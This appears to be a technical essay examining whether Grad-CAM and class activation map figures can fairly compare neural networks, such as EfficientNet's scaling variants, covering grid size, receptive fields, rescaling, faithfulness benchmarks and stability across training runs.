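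The figure in *Convolutional Block Attention Module* (2018), the conference version of the paper, shows 16 photographs with the probability each network gave to the correct class. In all 16, the probability rises from the plain network to squeeze-and-excitation and again to CBAM. In one photograph it goes from 1% to 60%. Even if half of all photographs showed that order, a random sample of 16 would all show it only about once in 65,000 tries. Woo and colleagues don't explain how they chose the photographs, but they probably chose ones on which CBAM did well. Their figure has eight times as many photographs as Tan and Le's, but it may be less representative.

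The conference version also reports a more careful comparison, using 50 random photographs that both the plain network and the CBAM network had classified correctly. For each photograph, 25 people saw the regions where each network's map exceeded 0.6, in shuffled order, and said which seemed more "class-discriminative". Of the 1,250 votes, 667 went to CBAM, 288 to the plain network and 295 to a tie.

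This is reasonable evidence that people prefer the CBAM maps, because the photographs were random and the order was hidden. But people were judging how the regions looked, and they couldn't know which pixels affected the score. In Draelos and Carin's study, online workers tended to judge the less faithful maps more focused on the object. The 0.6 cut-off may also have affected the result, because a flatter map has more area above it and so reveals more of the photograph. People may find a larger piece of an object easier to recognise.

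### The same argument in 2025 and 2026

Papers still use side-by-side maps to explain why a new method works. *Robust Lightweight Crack Classification for Real-Time UAV Bridge Inspection* (2026) compares a network for detecting cracks in bridges with and without CBAM. The maps with CBAM follow the cracks further and highlight less of the background. The paper treats this as a "clear explanation" for a rise in precision, the share of reported cracks that are real, from 0.8007 to 0.8347. The maps are consistent with that explanation but don't test it. Testing it would require changing the background and checking whether the network without CBAM produces a different number of false alarms.

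*A Self-Supervised Approach for Enhanced Feature Representations in Object Detection Tasks* (2026) makes a similar argument for a network first trained on unlabelled images. The network's maps cover whole objects where the baseline's cover fragments, and the paper offers this as the reason the network locates objects better. The explanation is more plausible here because both the maps and the result concern location, but it is still close to restating the result, since we would expect a network that locates objects better to produce such maps.

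*Attention-based Pin Site Image Classification in Orthopaedic Patients with External Fixators* (2026) compares EfficientNetV2 with a network that uses CBAM, on photographs of the skin around surgical pins. It describes the CBAM network's maps as wider, more precise, and closer to what a doctor would examine. Some of its pictures were made with Guided Grad-CAM, which failed Adebayo and colleagues' random-weight test, so sharp detail in them is little evidence of what either network learned.

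These papers use different standards for a good map. For the crack detector, highlighting less background counted as an improvement. *EnGraf-Net* (2025), which classifies objects into fine-grained categories, describes part of its network highlighting the surroundings as well as the object as a strength. Either standard can be sensible, since context helps with some tasks and misleads in others. But if researchers choose the standard after seeing the maps, they can interpret almost any difference as an improvement. They could take a wider map as evidence of better coverage, a narrower one as evidence of better focus, and one that includes the background as evidence that the model uses context.

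*Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules* (2025) favours one of its three networks partly because the maps fall on tumours when the network is right. But it also reports that networks can highlight relevant areas and still misclassify the image, and concludes that Grad-CAM shows where a model focuses but not why it classifies the image as it does.

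### The best case for such figures

Some authors base much weaker claims on their maps. *FEWT* (2025) compares maps from a robot's vision network before and after adding a new module, and finds that the highlighting becomes more concentrated on the objects the robot has to handle. It calls Grad-CAM an auxiliary tool and says that the maps don't prove the robot chose its actions correctly. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) includes a map for one diseased leaf as an illustration and leaves it out of the evaluation. *Deep Learning for Deepfake Image Detection* (2026) shows two models' maps side by side, one spread over the upper face and one focused near the eyes, and warns against treating the highlighted area as a verified sign of manipulation.

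Used this way, a map figure takes almost no work to make and can show things that an accuracy score doesn't. If a network's map highlights a hospital's metal token, someone should check whether the network uses the token. The CutMix figure led to a specific prediction about Mixup, and the researchers found that it was partly wrong only because they went on to test it with measurements.

Tan and Le's figure fits this role fairly well. They base their case for compound scaling on accuracy, bring in the maps only afterwards, and write that the model "tends to" focus on more relevant regions. The maps suggest that a network enlarged in only one dimension may overlook some of the objects in a crowded scene, a possibility the accuracy table alone would not have suggested.

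## Which differences between maps come from the scaling itself?

Some of the differences between Tan and Le's five heatmaps would appear even if all five networks responded to the same things. Enlarging a network can change the map grid and the share of the photograph that each cell takes in, and the software that turns the map into a picture can add further differences. Tan and Le attributed the differences to what the networks had learned to focus on.

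### How many cells cover an object

B0's map has one cell for every 32 pixels of image width, and adding layers or channels doesn't change that. The depth and width models therefore keep the 7×7 grid, while doubling the resolution gives 14×14. The compound model's resolution factor of 1.3 gives an image 291 pixels wide, though Tan and Le pair that factor with 299 pixels elsewhere in their paper. Either width gives a 10×10 grid when divided by 32 and rounded up. The grid sizes for the scaled models are calculated here because the paper doesn't list them.

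The table also shows how each grid would represent an object one fifth as wide as the photograph, such as a loaf in a bakery.

| Model | Map grid | Object's width in cells | Smallest spot, share of photo width | Closest separable objects, share of photo width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, depth ×4, width ×2 | 7×7 | 1.4 | 23% | 29% |
| Compound | about 10×10 | about 2 | 16% | 20% |
| Resolution ×2 | 14×14 | 2.8 | 11% | 14% |

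The last two columns depend on how software enlarges the map. Suppose one cell has a high value and its neighbours are at zero. Bilinear interpolation turns the cell into a spot that fades steadily to zero at the centres of its neighbours. The part of the spot above 20% of its peak, the cut-off Zhou and colleagues used for drawing boxes, is 1.6 cells wide, or 0.8 cells on each side of the centre. On a 7×7 grid that is 23% of the photograph's width, so even the smallest spot is wider than the loaf.

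Two neighbouring loaves appear as two spots only if a cooler cell lies between them, so their centres must be about two cells apart. If the centres are a fifth of the photograph apart, the 7×7 maps cannot separate the loaves, the compound model's map barely can, and the resolution model's map easily can. The compound model's map would therefore show more object detail than the depth or width model's, even if all three networks responded equally to every loaf.

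Averaging each 2×2 block of the 14×14 map would reduce it to the baseline's 7×7 grid and remove this advantage. The 10×10 map would need interpolation because 10 isn't a multiple of 7.

### The GoogLeNet comparison

Zhou and colleagues compared two versions of GoogLeNet with different grid sizes and attributed the original's worse localisation to its coarser grid.

The last column of the table below is calculated from their two error rates. Among the photographs where the network's five guesses included the right class, it gives the share with a good enough box.

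| Network | Map grid | Top-5 classification error | Top-5 localisation error | Good box when the class was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, original | 7×7 | 11.3% | 49.3% | 57% |
| GoogLeNet, modified | 14×14 | 13.2% | 43.0% | 66% |
| VGGnet, modified | 14×14 | 12.2% | 45.1% | 62% |
| AlexNet, modified | 13×13 | 26.3% | 52.2% | 65% |

Much of AlexNet's localisation error, the highest of the networks compared, comes from photographs for which it never guessed the right class. The error is therefore weak evidence against the grid explanation, even though AlexNet has a fine grid. With such photographs left out, all three networks with finer grids localise better than the original GoogLeNet, by 5 to 9 points. AlexNet's 65% may overstate how well it localises, since the photographs it classifies correctly are probably easier ones with large, clear objects.

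This is decent evidence that grid size matters, but the experiment also replaced GoogLeNet's last layers with a new one. Removing layers narrows the receptive fields, which could sharpen a map by itself.

A cleaner comparison would keep the photograph and the layers the same and change only the grid. In *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance*, Richter and Pal (2022) removed one of B0's five halvings, which should give a 14×14 grid from an ordinary 224-pixel photograph. The resulting network has the same 5.3 million parameters as B0 and classifies 78.5% of photographs correctly, compared with B0's 77.1%. Comparing the two networks' maps would show fairly directly what a finer grid does, although removing the halving also narrows the receptive fields.

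### Finer grids also raise accuracy

Tan and Le used the maps to help explain why the compound model is more accurate. But removing one halving raises accuracy, and if a finer grid improves both accuracy and the look of the map, the two will rise together even when the detail in the map doesn't explain the gain.

In *Non-discriminative data or weak model?*, Sandler, Baccash and colleagues (2019) separated the effect of the photograph's resolution from the effect of the resolution of the grids inside the network. They enlarged photographs from 112 pixels wide to 224, which gives the network its usual grids but doesn't restore lost detail. MobileNetV3, a small network for phones, classified 73.3% of the enlarged photographs correctly, compared with 75.1% of photographs with full detail. Accuracy fell much more when the whole network ran at 112 pixels, by nearly 8 points according to one of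 their figures and 12 according to another. Most of the loss at low resolution therefore came from the coarser grids.

They also built networks that keep the same grid from the first layer to the last. With 224-pixel photographs and 20 million parameters in each case, accuracy was 70.4% on a 7×7 grid, 77.6% on 14×14 and 80.6% on 28×28. The more accurate networks would also produce finer class activation maps, even though all three received the same photographs.

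B0 behaves similarly. Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021), in *Size Matters*, trained it on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 pixels, and it reached only 19% of the accuracy it had with 224-pixel photographs. When they enlarged them back to 224 pixels, it reached 64%, even though enlarging adds no information.

A simple control for the claim about detail would be to train the resolution model on 224-pixel photographs enlarged to 448 pixels. Its maps would have 14×14 cells, but the photographs would contain no more detail than the baseline's. If those maps looked as detailed as the ones in Tan and Le's figure, the extra detail would come from the grid.

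### What the grid cannot explain

Grid size alone doesn't determine which maps are best. The resolution model has the finest grid, with nearly twice as many cells as the compound model's, but Tan and Le preferred the compound model's maps. Grid size also can't explain any difference among the baseline, depth and width models, which share a coarser grid.

Compound scaling also does not need a finer grid to be more accurate. Richter and Pal report results for B3, which is close to the compound model in computation, with 224-pixel photographs instead of the usual 300. Its grid would be 7×7, like those of the depth and width models. It still reached 80.5% accuracy, compared with 81.6% at 300 pixels. Tan and Le's depth and width models reached 79.0% and 78.9% with nearly twice as much computation as B3 used at 224 pixels. The training settings may have differed, so this comparison between papers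 is rough. But it suggests a fairer way to compare maps, using B3 at 224 pixels alongside the depth and width models. If B3's maps still covered the objects better, grid size could not be the reason.

### How much of the photograph a cell takes in

One possible reason for the resolution model's less convincing maps is that its receptive fields didn't grow with its images. The theoretical receptive field has a fixed width in pixels, so doubling the width of the image halves the fraction of that width the field covers. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), a study of networks that learn by trial and error, uses this fixed width to calculate what fraction of an image one cell's receptive field covers.

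The first two columns of figures below come from applying the formula in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* to Tan and Le's list of layers. (The same calculation gives 3,079 pixels for B7, matching Richter and Pal's figure.) The last column assumes that every model's effective receptive field has a spread ($\sigma$) of 60 pixels. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* measured about that spread in the deeper ResNets but didn't test EfficientNets.

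| Model | Theoretical field (pixels) | Theoretical field ÷ image width | Assumed $\sigma$ ÷ image width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, width ×2 | 851 | 3.8 | 27% |
| Depth ×4 | 3,695 | 16.5 | 27% |
| Resolution ×2 | 851 | 1.9 | 13% |
| Compound | 1,407 | 4.7 | 20% |

The resolution model's theoretical field is still nearly twice as wide as its photograph, so the explanation works only if the effective field is what matters. The loaf is about 45 pixels wide in the baseline's photograph and 90 in the resolution model's. If the effective field stays the same in pixels, a cell over the loaf covers a smaller part of it and less of its surroundings. The network might then respond strongly to a few distinctive parts and weakly to the rest of the object, which would fit Tan and Le's remark that some models fail to capture all the objects. In that case the difference would come at least partly from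 the network relying on smaller parts, and not only from how the map is drawn.

Some evidence supports the assumption that the effective field stays the same. *Resolution learning in deep convolutional networks using scale-space theory* (2021) reports that the effective field of a standard U-Net, a type of network that labels pixels, stayed roughly constant as its input images were scaled up. Adding width doesn't seem to enlarge the field either. In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, a wider version of ResNet-50 had a $\sigma$ of 60 pixels, compared with 64 for the ordinary version.

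Images can also be too large for a network. Richter and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of images 32 pixels wide. Enlarging the images to 224 pixels raised accuracy from 84.6% to 92.8%, but accuracy fell to 86.8% at 1,024 pixels. At that size, the first half of the network did little to improve the answer. B0 is a much milder case, since doubling its resolution made it more accurate.

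The squeeze-and-excitation modules in EfficientNet bring information from the whole photograph to every cell, but they may not make up for a narrow receptive field. In *Should You Go Deeper?*, Richter, Schöning and colleagues (2021) added such modules to ResNet-18 and found that this didn't change which layers improved the answer. They concluded that the modules change how a layer extracts features, while the receptive field still limits the size of those features.

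The first step in testing the explanation would be to measure the effective fields of all five EfficientNets. If the resolution model's field were twice as wide in pixels as the baseline's, the explanation would be wrong. If the two fields were about the same width, the next step would be to widen the resolution model's field without changing the grid and check whether its maps then covered the objects they had missed.

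Sandler and colleagues used a suitable method, dilation, which spaces out a filter's weights so that it covers a larger area. They were testing the opposite worry, that low-resolution networks do badly because their receptive fields cover too much of the image. They dilated MobileNetV3's filters so that at 224 pixels they covered as much of the image as they normally would at 112. Accuracy rose slightly, from 75.15% to 75.6%, perhaps partly because they also enlarged some filters. Wide coverage was therefore not the problem, but the small gain gives little reason to think that narrow coverage lowers accuracy much. Narrow coverage could still have a larger effect on the maps.

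Depth scaling raises the opposite concern, that a cell may draw on too much of the picture. Each extra layer on the 7×7 grid can pass information between neighbouring cells. Richter and colleagues trained a separate small classifier on each cell of VGG16, using 32-pixel pictures, much smaller than the network's receptive field. In the last layer, the classifier for any single cell did about as well as one using all the cells pooled together. A map from such a network could show heat far from the object.

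In EfficientNets, skip connections around the added layers should limit this effect. Richter and Pal found that 299 pixels is the smallest image size at which every layer can still take in more of the surrounding image, even along the path with the narrowest receptive field. This size was the same for every network from B0 to B5, although B5 is much deeper. By this measure, 224-pixel photographs are too small for some of the baseline's layers, and making the network deeper hardly changes that.

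Until someone measures these effects, people can use them to explain almost any ranking of the maps. The finer grid helps the resolution model and the narrower coverage hurts it, so either a high or a low rank can be explained. The compound model lies between the resolution model and the baseline on grid size, and probably on effective coverage too, so if it ranks first, people can always credit its combination of grid size and coverage.

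### What rescaling hides

Rescaling each heatmap to its own maximum removes the differences in strength between networks. Suppose two networks produce these maps for the same class:

$$[10,\,5;\;1,\,0]\qquad\text{and}\qquad[1,\,0.5;\;0.1,\,0].$$

The first map averages 4 and the second 0.4, so the first network has ten times as much evidence for the class. If the only other class scores 0, the first network gives the class a probability of 98% and the second gives it 60%. Dividing each map by its maximum turns both into $[1,0.5;0.1,0]$, so the heatmaps are identical, as are any boxes drawn at 20% of the maximum.

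Rescaling can also create a difference where the evidence is the same. Suppose three objects occupy three cells, and two networks have the maps $[4,4;4,0]$ and $[16,4;4,0]$. Both networks have the same amount of evidence from the second and third objects. After rescaling, the maps are $[1,1;1,0]$ and $[1,0.25;0.25,0]$, and the second network appears to have barely detected those two objects.

A finer grid can cause this by itself. Two loaves might each fill one cell of a coarse map with a value of 2, one because of a small detail and the other because of its whole surface. On a grid twice as fine, the first loaf might become $[8,0;0,0]$ and the second $[2,2;2,2]$. Both still average 2, so they contribute equally to the class score. They are equally bright on the coarse heatmap, but on the fine one the second loaf is a quarter as bright as the first loaf's peak.

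The resolution model's maps could therefore seem to miss objects only because its grid is finer, even if the networks don't differ in their receptive fields or in what they rely on. This would be easy to check by averaging the 14×14 map down to 7×7 before rescaling and seeing whether the missing objects reappear.

Putting all five maps on one colour scale would preserve differences in strength. Subtracting one class's map from another's removes any pattern that a network adds to the maps of all classes, so the result would suit a shared scale better than an ordinary map.

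### Which class, and how confident the network is

A map also depends on which class it shows. If one network predicts "dome" and another predicts "palace" for the same photograph, and each network's map shows its predicted class, the maps may differ for that reason alone.

This would happen often enough to matter. The baseline is wrong on 22.7% of the validation photographs, so at least one of Tan and Le's five networks is wrong on at least that share. They picked two photographs at random. If they drew each map for the predicted class, the chance that at least one of the ten maps is for a wrong class is therefore at least

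$$1-0.773^2\approx40\%.$$

Drawing every map for the correct class avoids this problem, but it can make a network's answer look better than it was, because rescaling hides how low a probability the network gave that class. Tan and Le's figure would be easier to interpret if it showed the class and its probability beside each map, as the CBAM figure does for the correct class.

### Artefacts by scaling method

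Rescaling the maps, the choice of class and differences in confidence can affect a comparison between any two networks. The table lists the further differences that each way of enlarging B0 can cause. The effects of grid size follow from the calculations above, while the effects of receptive fields are possible but still need to be measured in EfficientNets.

| Scaling method | Map grid | Share of the photo a cell takes in | How the heatmap may differ from the baseline's |
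|---|---|---|---|
| Depth ×4 | 7×7, unchanged | Much larger in theory, perhaps unchanged in effect | Heat may spread further from the object |
| Width ×2 | 7×7, unchanged | About the same | Little change expected, though raw values may be on a different scale |
| Resolution ×2 | 14×14 | Half the width | Smaller, better separated spots; evenly spread evidence looks fainter; large objects may be only partly highlighted |
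| Compound | about 10×10 | Somewhat larger in theory, perhaps a quarter narrower in effect | The same changes as for resolution ×2, but weaker |

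## Are maps equally accurate for small and large networks, and stable across training runs?

Drawing Tan and Le's five maps on the same grid and colour scale would remove several artefacts, but comparing them would still rest on two assumptions. One is that the maps are about equally faithful for all five networks. If a small network's map usually shows what its class score depends on and a large network's map often doesn't, a difference between the two may come from how faithful the maps are. The other is that training any of the networks again would give much the same map.

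### Deleting one patch at a time

Many tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for comparing networks. For example, when a test removes pixels in order of their heat, the results also depend on how confident the network tends to be. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, designed a measure that avoids this problem. They divide a photograph into 16 square patches, delete one patch at a time and record how far the score for the correct class falls. Then they add up the map's values in each patch and check whether removing the patches with the most heat lowers the class score most.

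They use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the patches. It is 1 if the two orders agree completely, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Take a photograph with four patches and a class score of 10:

| Deleted patch | Score without it | Fall in score | Map total | Rank by fall | Rank by map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
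| Top right | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bottom left | 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 11 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The map gets the most and least important patches right and swaps the other two. If $d$ is the difference between a patch's two ranks and $P$ is the number of patches, the correlation is

$$r=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{P(P^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\,(0+1+1+0)}{4\times 15}=0.8.$$

Multiplying the whole map by 100, or all the falls by 10, would leave the correlation at 0.8, so larger class scores don't by themselves improve a network's result. A single photograph is weak evidence, since 4 of the 24 possible orders of four patches would score at least 0.8. Hesse and colleagues average the correlation over the whole ImageNet validation set.

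Deleting a patch means filling it with a uniform colour. A network that was never trained on blank squares may react to the square itself as well as to the loss of what was there. To prevent this, the researchers first trained each network for 30 more passes through the data, with one random patch blanked out in half of the images, so that blank patches appeared as often in training as in the test. ResNet-50's accuracy on intact photographs barely changed, from 76.1% to 76.9%. Its accuracy on photographs missing the patch whose removal did the most damage rose from 41.9% to 54.0%.

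The extra training changed some results substantially. Grad-CAM scored 0.342 on the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.236 on the retrained one, which suggests that some of the earlier agreement came from the network's reaction to unfamiliar blank squares. The test now applies to a slightly altered network, but the alteration seems small, because retraining changed the Grad-CAM maps about a quarter as much as they differ between ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

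### How good are the maps on one network?

Hesse and colleagues tested 23 methods. The table shows some of their results, including those for BagNet-33 and a "B-cos" version of ResNet-50, two networks designed to be easier to explain.

| Method | Network | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | BagNet-33 | 0.797 |
| Built-in map | B-cos ResNet-50 | 0.314 |
| Integrated Gradients, random starting image | ResNet-50 | 0.255 |
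| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.236 |
| XGrad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.236 |
| Grad-CAM++ | ResNet-50 | 0.213 |
| RISE | ResNet-50 | 0.131 |

Integrated Gradients, the best of the methods that work on any network, adds up gradients along a path from a starting image to the photograph. RISE covers random parts of the photograph and measures the effect. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM get the same score on ResNet-50 because, with its global average pooling, both reproduce the class activation map without its negative values.

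A correlation of 0.236 is low. If the two rankings behave roughly like normally distributed variables, the map orders about 58% of pairs of patches correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. BagNet-33's 0.797 corresponds to about 80%. On one photograph with 16 patches, a random map would often reach 0.236, since the correlations of random maps scatter around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{15}\approx0.26$. The average over 50,000 photographs is far too high to be due to chance, so the maps contain information about reliance, but any single map is a poor guide to it.

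The results were worse for small patches. With 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06. Each patch is 28 pixels wide in a 224-pixel photograph, close to the 32 pixels that one cell of a 7×7 grid covers. Deleting such a small patch may change the classifier's output too little to rank the patches reliably, so the maps may be better than these scores suggest. Still, these scores are weak evidence that the network relies on the fine detail in a heatmap.

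BagNet-33 shows that a high score is possible. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built this network so that each cell depends on only 33×33 pixels and the class score is the average of the cells' contributions. Because of this design, deleting a patch can affect only the cells that overlap it, and the map nearly predicts the test result. In ResNet-50, a cell also depends on pixels well outside its own square, and a patch's effect can depend on the rest of the photograph. BagNet-33's simpler design makes it less accurate, at 68.4% after the extra training compared with 76.9% for ResNet-50.

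### The scores fall as networks grow

Hesse and colleagues then ran several methods on ResNets with 18, 50, 101 and 152 layers. The scores fell as depth increased, and a series of VGG networks showed the same decline. Scores also fell for almost all methods when the researchers replaced ResNet-50 with a wider version. The paper plots these results without giving exact values, but it reports that, relative to the accuracy gained, adding depth lowered the scores more than adding width did.

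A growing receptive field probably doesn't explain the decline, since *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* found that the effective field didn't grow from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152. The decline also affected methods that don't use the last layer's coarse grid, so it isn't specific to class activation maps. Hesse and colleagues had expected it, reasoning that networks with more parameters may be more complex and so harder to summarise in a map.

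If EfficientNets behave the same way, the maps in Tan and Le's figure differ in faithfulness. The model with four times the baseline's depth might have the least faithful map, and the compound model, with only 1.4 times the depth and 1.2 times the width, a more faithful one. An observer could then mistake a more faithful map for evidence that the network relies on better regions. But this is a guess, because the experiment included no EfficientNets. It also didn't vary the input resolution, one of the three changes that make up compound scaling, so it gives no information about the resolution model.

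### Do larger networks have spare evidence?

Another possible reason for the decline is that a larger network may recognise an object from several clues, any one of which is enough. Deleting one patch then has little effect, even though the network uses all the clues.

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, with a head in each of two patches, a collar in a third and grass in the fourth. The score for "dog" is 10 if at least one head is visible and 4 if neither is. Deleting the collar lowers the score by 1. A map that gives the heads 5 each, the collar 1 and the grass 0 seems sensible. But deleting either head alone doesn't change the score, and neither does deleting the grass, so the rank correlation between the map's values and the drops in score is −0.27 (with ties sharing their average rank). The map fails the test even though deleting both heads would lower the score by 6.

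Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that tests like theirs assume a network processes each patch independently, which isn't necessarily true. They defend this as a necessary simplification, since any account of a network other than the network itself is inexact. This reasonably justifies using the score to rank methods on one network, but the argument is weaker for comparisons between networks, because the simplification may fit small networks better than large ones.

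Brendel and Bethge found evidence that it does. In their experiments, deeper networks such as ResNet-152 had stronger interactions between parts of the image than VGG-16 did, and were less sensitive to masking small areas. Hesse and colleagues' accuracy figures also support this. The table shows accuracy after the extra training, with the photographs intact and with the most damaging patch deleted.

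| Network | Intact | Worst patch deleted | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.6% | 43.4% | 27.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.9% | 54.0% | 23.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.9% | 55.9% | 22.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.8% | 57.5% | 21.3 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.5% | 57.7% | 20.8 |
| BagNet-33 | 68.4% | 55.2% | 13.2 |

The larger ResNets lose less accuracy, as expected if they have spare evidence, but this may also be because the correct class starts with a bigger lead over the wrong ones. BagNet-33 loses the least, yet has by far the best maps. It spreads its evidence over many patches but adds up their contributions, so each deletion still has a separate effect. Having many clues therefore doesn't spoil the test unless one clue can replace another, and we can't tell from the accuracy figures how often that happens.

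Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) provide more recent support in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*. They searched for the smallest set of pixels that is enough for a network to give its original answer when everything else is blanked out. The sets averaged about 24% of the image for Inception V3, 13–14% for three versions of ResNet-152 and 5–8% for three large networks with the more modern ConvNeXt-V2 design. If 5% of a photograph is enough, the rest has plenty of room for another sufficient set, and the paper shows a photograph of a peacock that contains several.

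However, the study has no series of networks that differ only in depth or width, and its networks also differed in input size and initial training data. A small set may partly reflect how well a network classifies mostly blank images, because these networks had no extra training on such images.

So the lower scores of large ResNets may exaggerate how much worse their maps are. Deleting patches in pairs would help to test this. Sixteen patches make 120 pairs, and if the maps of ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 predicted the effect of deleting pairs equally well, spare evidence would be the likely explanation for the gap in scores. Even then, it wouldn't be safe to compare the maps side by side, because a red patch on a large network's map would be less likely to mark something the classification depends on than a red patch on a small network's map.

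### Two comparisons on medical images

Qiu, Rivaz and Xiao (2023), in *Is visual explanation with Grad-CAM more reliable for deeper neural networks?*, compared Grad-CAM maps from networks of different depths that detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. They scaled each map so that its hottest point was 1, then subtracted the average heat outside the affected area from the average heat inside it.

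| Network | Diagnostic accuracy | Heat inside minus heat outside |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.6% | 0.162 |
| ResNet-34 | 87.2% | 0.133 |
| ResNet-50 | 88.2% | 0.142 |
| ResNet-101 | 87.6% | 0.183 |

Qiu and colleagues found no steady trend in localisation with network depth. ResNet-101's maps localised significantly better than ResNet-34's, although the two networks classified almost equally accurately. This doesn't contradict the decline that Hesse and colleagues found, which was in faithfulness. Qiu and colleagues' study covers one disease and one dataset. It reports no repeated training runs, so the difference between ResNet-101 and ResNet-34 might not hold after retraining.

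*Seeing Isn't Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, January 2026) compares ResNet-50, ResNet-101, DenseNet-161, EfficientNet-B0 and a vision transformer on lung CT scans. It defines measures of overlap with tumours, the fall in confidence when the highlighted area is masked, and agreement between training runs. But it gives no values for any of these measures, and its conclusions about the maps come from ten example scans.

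In those examples, ResNet-50's maps were broad, ResNet-101's were scattered and EfficientNet-B0's found the tumour in some scans but not others. The paper's abstract says Grad-CAM is much less faithful for the transformer, while its results section says the transformer's localisation was the most precise. Both could be true, since a precise-looking map can be unfaithful, but the study gives no numbers to show that they are. It therefore adds little evidence about whether maps are equally faithful for small and large networks.

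### What happens when you train the same network again?

Training starts from random weights in the final layer, and often in the whole network, and uses the images in random order. So two runs can end with nearly the same accuracy but different feature maps.

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained two Inception V3 networks to detect collapsed lungs and two to detect pneumonia, all starting from weights trained on ImageNet. The networks in each pair performed about equally well, with AUCs of 0.889 and 0.907 for collapsed lungs and 0.936 and 0.940 for pneumonia. The researchers compared each pair's maps of the same X-ray using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common.

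A method counted as repeatable if its index averaged more than 0.5. Grad-CAM failed for collapsed lungs and passed for pneumonia, but its exact values appear only in a plot. XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, was the most repeatable of the eight methods, with 0.643 for collapsed lungs and 0.836 for pneumonia. SmoothGrad was the least repeatable, with 0.176 and 0.270.

The cut-off of 0.5 is hard to defend for Grad-CAM. In another part of the study, Arun and colleagues compared maps that one network produced for randomly paired X-rays. The similarity between these maps averaged 0.435 for collapsed lungs and 0.542 for pneumonia, because smooth maps on a coarse grid tend to look alike. In the pneumonia test, the average pair of maps from unrelated X-rays would therefore pass as repeatable. A fairer cut-off for each disease would be its average for random pairs, and repeatability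 would be judged by how far the similarity between two networks' maps of the same X-ray exceeds it.

The grid can also exaggerate disagreement, because these Grad-CAM maps have 10×10 cells and, as Arun and colleagues point out, a change in one cell can greatly alter the enlarged map. A short first version of the study, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), found considerable differences between the two runs' maps for every method it tested. Both versions used only one pair of networks per disease, so they can't show how much the agreement varies from pair to pair.

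In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (April 2026), Re Depaolini and Hasson used more runs, training ten variants of each of six networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. They compared the variants' Grad-CAM maps by correlating the values across pixels and by measuring how much the hottest 5% of pixels overlapped (shared area divided by combined area).

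| Network | Correlation between maps | Overlap of hottest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.78 | 0.41 |

An overlap of 0.46 means that two equally large regions share about 63% of their area, while ResNet-152's 0.77 means they share about 87%. EfficientNet-B3's maps were the second least stable of the six by both measures, and the least stable when the researchers used LIME instead of Grad-CAM, although the paper's abstract describes them as particularly stable.

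These figures probably understate how much maps vary between complete training runs. Re Depaolini and Hasson trained only a small network on top of fixed, pretrained convolutional layers, so all ten variants started with identical feature maps. The class activation maps could differ only because the variants weighted the channels differently or because the researchers removed different channels as unhelpful before drawing the maps. Full retraining would change the feature maps too. However, each variant trained on a different selection of the images, which adds variation that repeated training on the same images wouldn't have. The task was also to predict a rating, not a class, so the figures may not apply to ImageNet classifiers.

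Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, retrained networks repeatedly on the same data, changing the random seed, the order of the images or the amount of dropout. To compare two networks, they trained a simple classifier to tell which one had produced an explanation. They scored consistency from 0%, when the classifier is always right, to 100%, when it can only guess. The average was about 33%, which corresponds to the classifier being right about five times in six.

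That is a strict standard, because a classifier can use small, systematic differences that a person would never notice in the heatmaps. The experiments used Integrated Gradients and SHAP, not Grad-CAM. SHAP alters parts of the input to estimate how much each one contributes. The results show that retraining changes explanations in detectable ways, but not that the highlighted regions move from one object to another.

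### Why one run per method is not enough

Suppose a researcher trains one network with method A and one with method B and measures the share of each network's heat that falls on the object, averaged over many photographs. The difference between the two results is

$$D=(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(\varepsilon_A-\varepsilon_B).$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the methods' averages over many training runs, and $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ are the amounts by which these two runs differ from those averages. The researcher wants to know the first bracket but observes only the sum of the two. With one run per method, the researcher cannot tell how large the second bracket is likely to be.

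If runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the second bracket has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. Averaging $n$ runs of each method reduces it to $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. If $\sigma$ is 3 percentage points, two equally good methods would typically differ by about 4 points with one run each, and about 2 points with five. Comparing five methods, as Tan and Le did, makes a chance difference even more likely. With one run each, the best and worst of five equally good methods would be about 7 points apart on average.

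Using more photographs averages out chance differences between individual photographs, but not differences between training runs, such as one network happening to learn a broader pattern of features. The significance test that favoured ResNet-101 over ResNet-34 on collapsed lungs accounts for variation between X-rays but not between runs. Both kinds of variation can affect a comparison of two photographs, like Tan and Le's.

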